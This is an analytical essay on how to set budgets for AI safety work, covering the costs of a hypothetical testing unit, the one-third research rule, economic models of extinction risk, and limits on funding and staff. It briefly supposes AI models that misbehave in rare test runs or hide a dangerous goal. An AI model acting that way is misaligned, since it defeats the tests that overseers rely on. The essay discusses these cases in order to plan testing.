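The simplest way to estimate a budget is to list the work and price it. For example, a hypothetical unit tests ten new AI models a year and has 80 staff, who cost $250,000 each including overheads. It runs each of 200 tests 50 times on every model, because a model can behave differently on each attempt. That makes 100,000 runs a year.

The price of a run depends mainly on how long the model works. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, 100,000 four-hour runs cost $9 million. Secure offices and computers for handling unreleased models and classified information about weapons add $4 million. The total budget is $33 million.

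Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per run | 0.5 | 4 | 40 | $25m to $114m |
| Number of staff | 40 | 80 | 160 | $23m to $53m |
| Cost per member of staff | $200,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $29m to $53m |
| Secure facilities | $2m | $4m | $8m | $31m to $37m |

The total depends most on how long each run lasts. The unit can't use only short runs, because a half-hour test won't show whether a model can carry out an attack that takes days. It could run each 40-hour test five times instead of 50, which would bring the computing bill back to $9 million. But if a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, that cut would lower the chance of catching it at least once from 92 per cent to 23 per cent.

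Rarer failures cost far more to find. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching something a model does once in 1,000 runs, the unit would need about 3,000 runs of each test. Even at four hours a run, the computing would cost $540 million a year. Nobody can work out the unit's budget until someone decides how rare a failure it must catch, and AI has no standard for that.

A costed list would still help an official see which tests would be lost with a smaller budget. It wouldn't show that these 200 tests were the right ones. Depending on the assumptions, an honest advocate could use it to defend something close to either the $20 million or the $100 million that members of Congress have proposed for CAISI. Such lists also work much better for testing than for open-ended research like the Superalignment team's, for which nobody could have written one.

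### A third of the research budget

In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and 24 co-authors, including several of the best-known AI researchers, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They did not try to list the work that needed funding.

One reason they gave is that the possible harm includes human extinction, yet only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. They also argued that companies can make AI more capable by training bigger models with more computing power, but can't solve the safety problems that way. And because few people have worked on many of these problems, more research may well make progress.

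These are good reasons to spend more than companies do now, but they support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The paper also describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, which is true only if another third goes to something else.

Anthropic is far below a third by its own count. About 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, so a broader definition of safety work would give a higher figure.

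Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. By a very rough calculation, if 6 per cent of that went to safety, it came to about $360 million. To reach a third, or almost $2 billion, Anthropic would have had to move $1.6 billion of computing to safety in those six months.

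An AI developer could partly meet a target for safety research by relabelling its dual-purpose work as safety work, since outsiders find it hard to tell safety research from capability research (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

A fixed share also leaves out timing. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. He finds that the company should do more of its extra safety work early, because what it learns then reduces every later danger. In his main scenario, moving computing power from customers to early safety work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14. Gan says these results come from judgements about risk, since no one has estimated the real probabilities.

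A company or a research council can apply the one-third rule to its budget immediately. The rule is little help to an official who funds CAISI or AISI, because a testing body has no capability research budget to take a third of.

### What the lives at risk would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate the best amount for a whole country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or the danger has passed. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

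*u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

Here *u(c)* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of life afterwards, and *β* discounts it because it lies in the future. The chance of extinction, *δ(x)*, falls as spending rises:

*δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))*

Without spending, the risk is *δ₀*. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of that risk, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. The person should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar spent on consumption.

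For his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk over the next decade. He assumes that money can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $10 million, in line with the value of a statistical life that American agencies use, and gives no weight to future generations. The 1 per cent is cautious compared with the median answer in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question.

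With these inputs, the best amount to spend in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations, but it was zero in a third of them.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
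|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend on AI safety falls if the money is either less or more effective than in the baseline. If it is less effective, less of it is worth spending, and if it is very effective, a smaller sum is enough. If it is only one-fifth as effective, the best amount is zero. So an official who learned only that safety research had become more productive would not know whether to raise or cut the budget.

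The 15.8 per cent is also hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. At $10 million a life, removing the whole 1 per cent risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, or about 12 per cent of GDP per person a year for ten years. The model's recommended spending is higher than that, but would remove only a third of the risk. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure safety spending in units of ten years' income and the value of life in units of one year's, which would overstate the value of each life tenfold.

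In a simpler check with the same inputs, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. If the risk were 5 per cent, the benefit would be $125,000. Very large budgets may therefore make sense, but only if the risk is several times higher than Jones's baseline or the spending reduces it considerably more effectively.

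Other economists have questioned parts of this approach. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what it would gain by doing so. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use another model and conclude that even a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever. But they assume this payment would guarantee a future in which AI brings abundance, so their figure measures what complete safety would be worth and doesn't show that spending could achieve it.

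An official deciding on a smaller budget can calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to be worth the money. If each life is valued at $10 million, a $100 million testing programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of AI killing all 340 million Americans by at least 3 in 100 million. Jones's baseline implies that $100 million would lower it by about 1 in 100 million, which is too little. But if one of the programme's tests led a company to fix a dangerous model, the reduction might be thousands of times larger than required. Nobody can measure changes this small, so the method can justify substantial spending on AI safety in general but can't show whether a particular programme is worth its cost.

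### How much the field can absorb

Philanthropists' spending is the easiest part to count. The funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving would provide more than half of the 2026 total. Many of the bulletin's entries are guesses, and some grants may appear twice. In 2017 the whole field spent about $9 million, according to an estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

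*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023. That looks doubtful, because its count of about $335 million in individual grants from 2024 to mid-2026 leaves out donors' overall totals. Coefficient Giving alone gave about $400 million in 2025, more than four times AISI's budget that year.

Nobody can accurately total what companies spend on AI safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus does not disclose the company's spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If Anthropic's safety computing continued at the rate estimated above, it would cost about $0.7 billion in 2026. Adding philanthropy brings the total to $2.5 billion, excluding Anthropic's safety salaries, all other companies and all governments. By comparison, Jones thinks most of his scenarios would justify spending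 one per cent of American GDP, or about $290 billion.

The AI safety field probably has too few people to spend $290 billion. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The estimate relies on guesswork and leaves out some company staff, but even if the true number were ten times as high, $290 billion would come to about $26 million per person.

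Philanthropic funding already seems to be growing faster than the workforce. The workforce grew by about 40 per cent a year, while funders expected to more than triple their giving in 2026. Some of the extra money will pay for computing power or for several years of work at once, so it won't necessarily be wasted. But if skilled people or good ideas are scarcer than money, a larger budget may mostly raise salaries or fund weaker projects.

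Supporters of more spending concede that its results are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues don't know whether technical work can solve the main problems in time, and they doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to assess AI themselves. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the returns on its safety investments are unclear and that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers.

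AI could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the research itself. The nine agents in the experiment closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. If computing power can replace researchers this cheaply, the field could use far more money than its current number of researchers could spend. However, the agents had about ten times as many working hours as the researchers, and the task had a score that showed which ideas worked, whereas there is no such score for whether a model is hiding a dangerous goal.

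Testing bodies also need time to train people. If every two experienced testers can train one new colleague a year, the invented unit of 80 can grow to 120 after one year, 180 after two and 270 after three. If an official paid for all 270 people at once, the unit would receive $67.5 million for salaries but could use only $30 million of it in the first year. The official would do better to pay for as many people as the unit can train and decide again the following year, which doesn't require knowing how large the unit should eventually be. If Gan is right that early safety work does the most good, that is also a reason to start hiring before anyone has agreed on the final figure.
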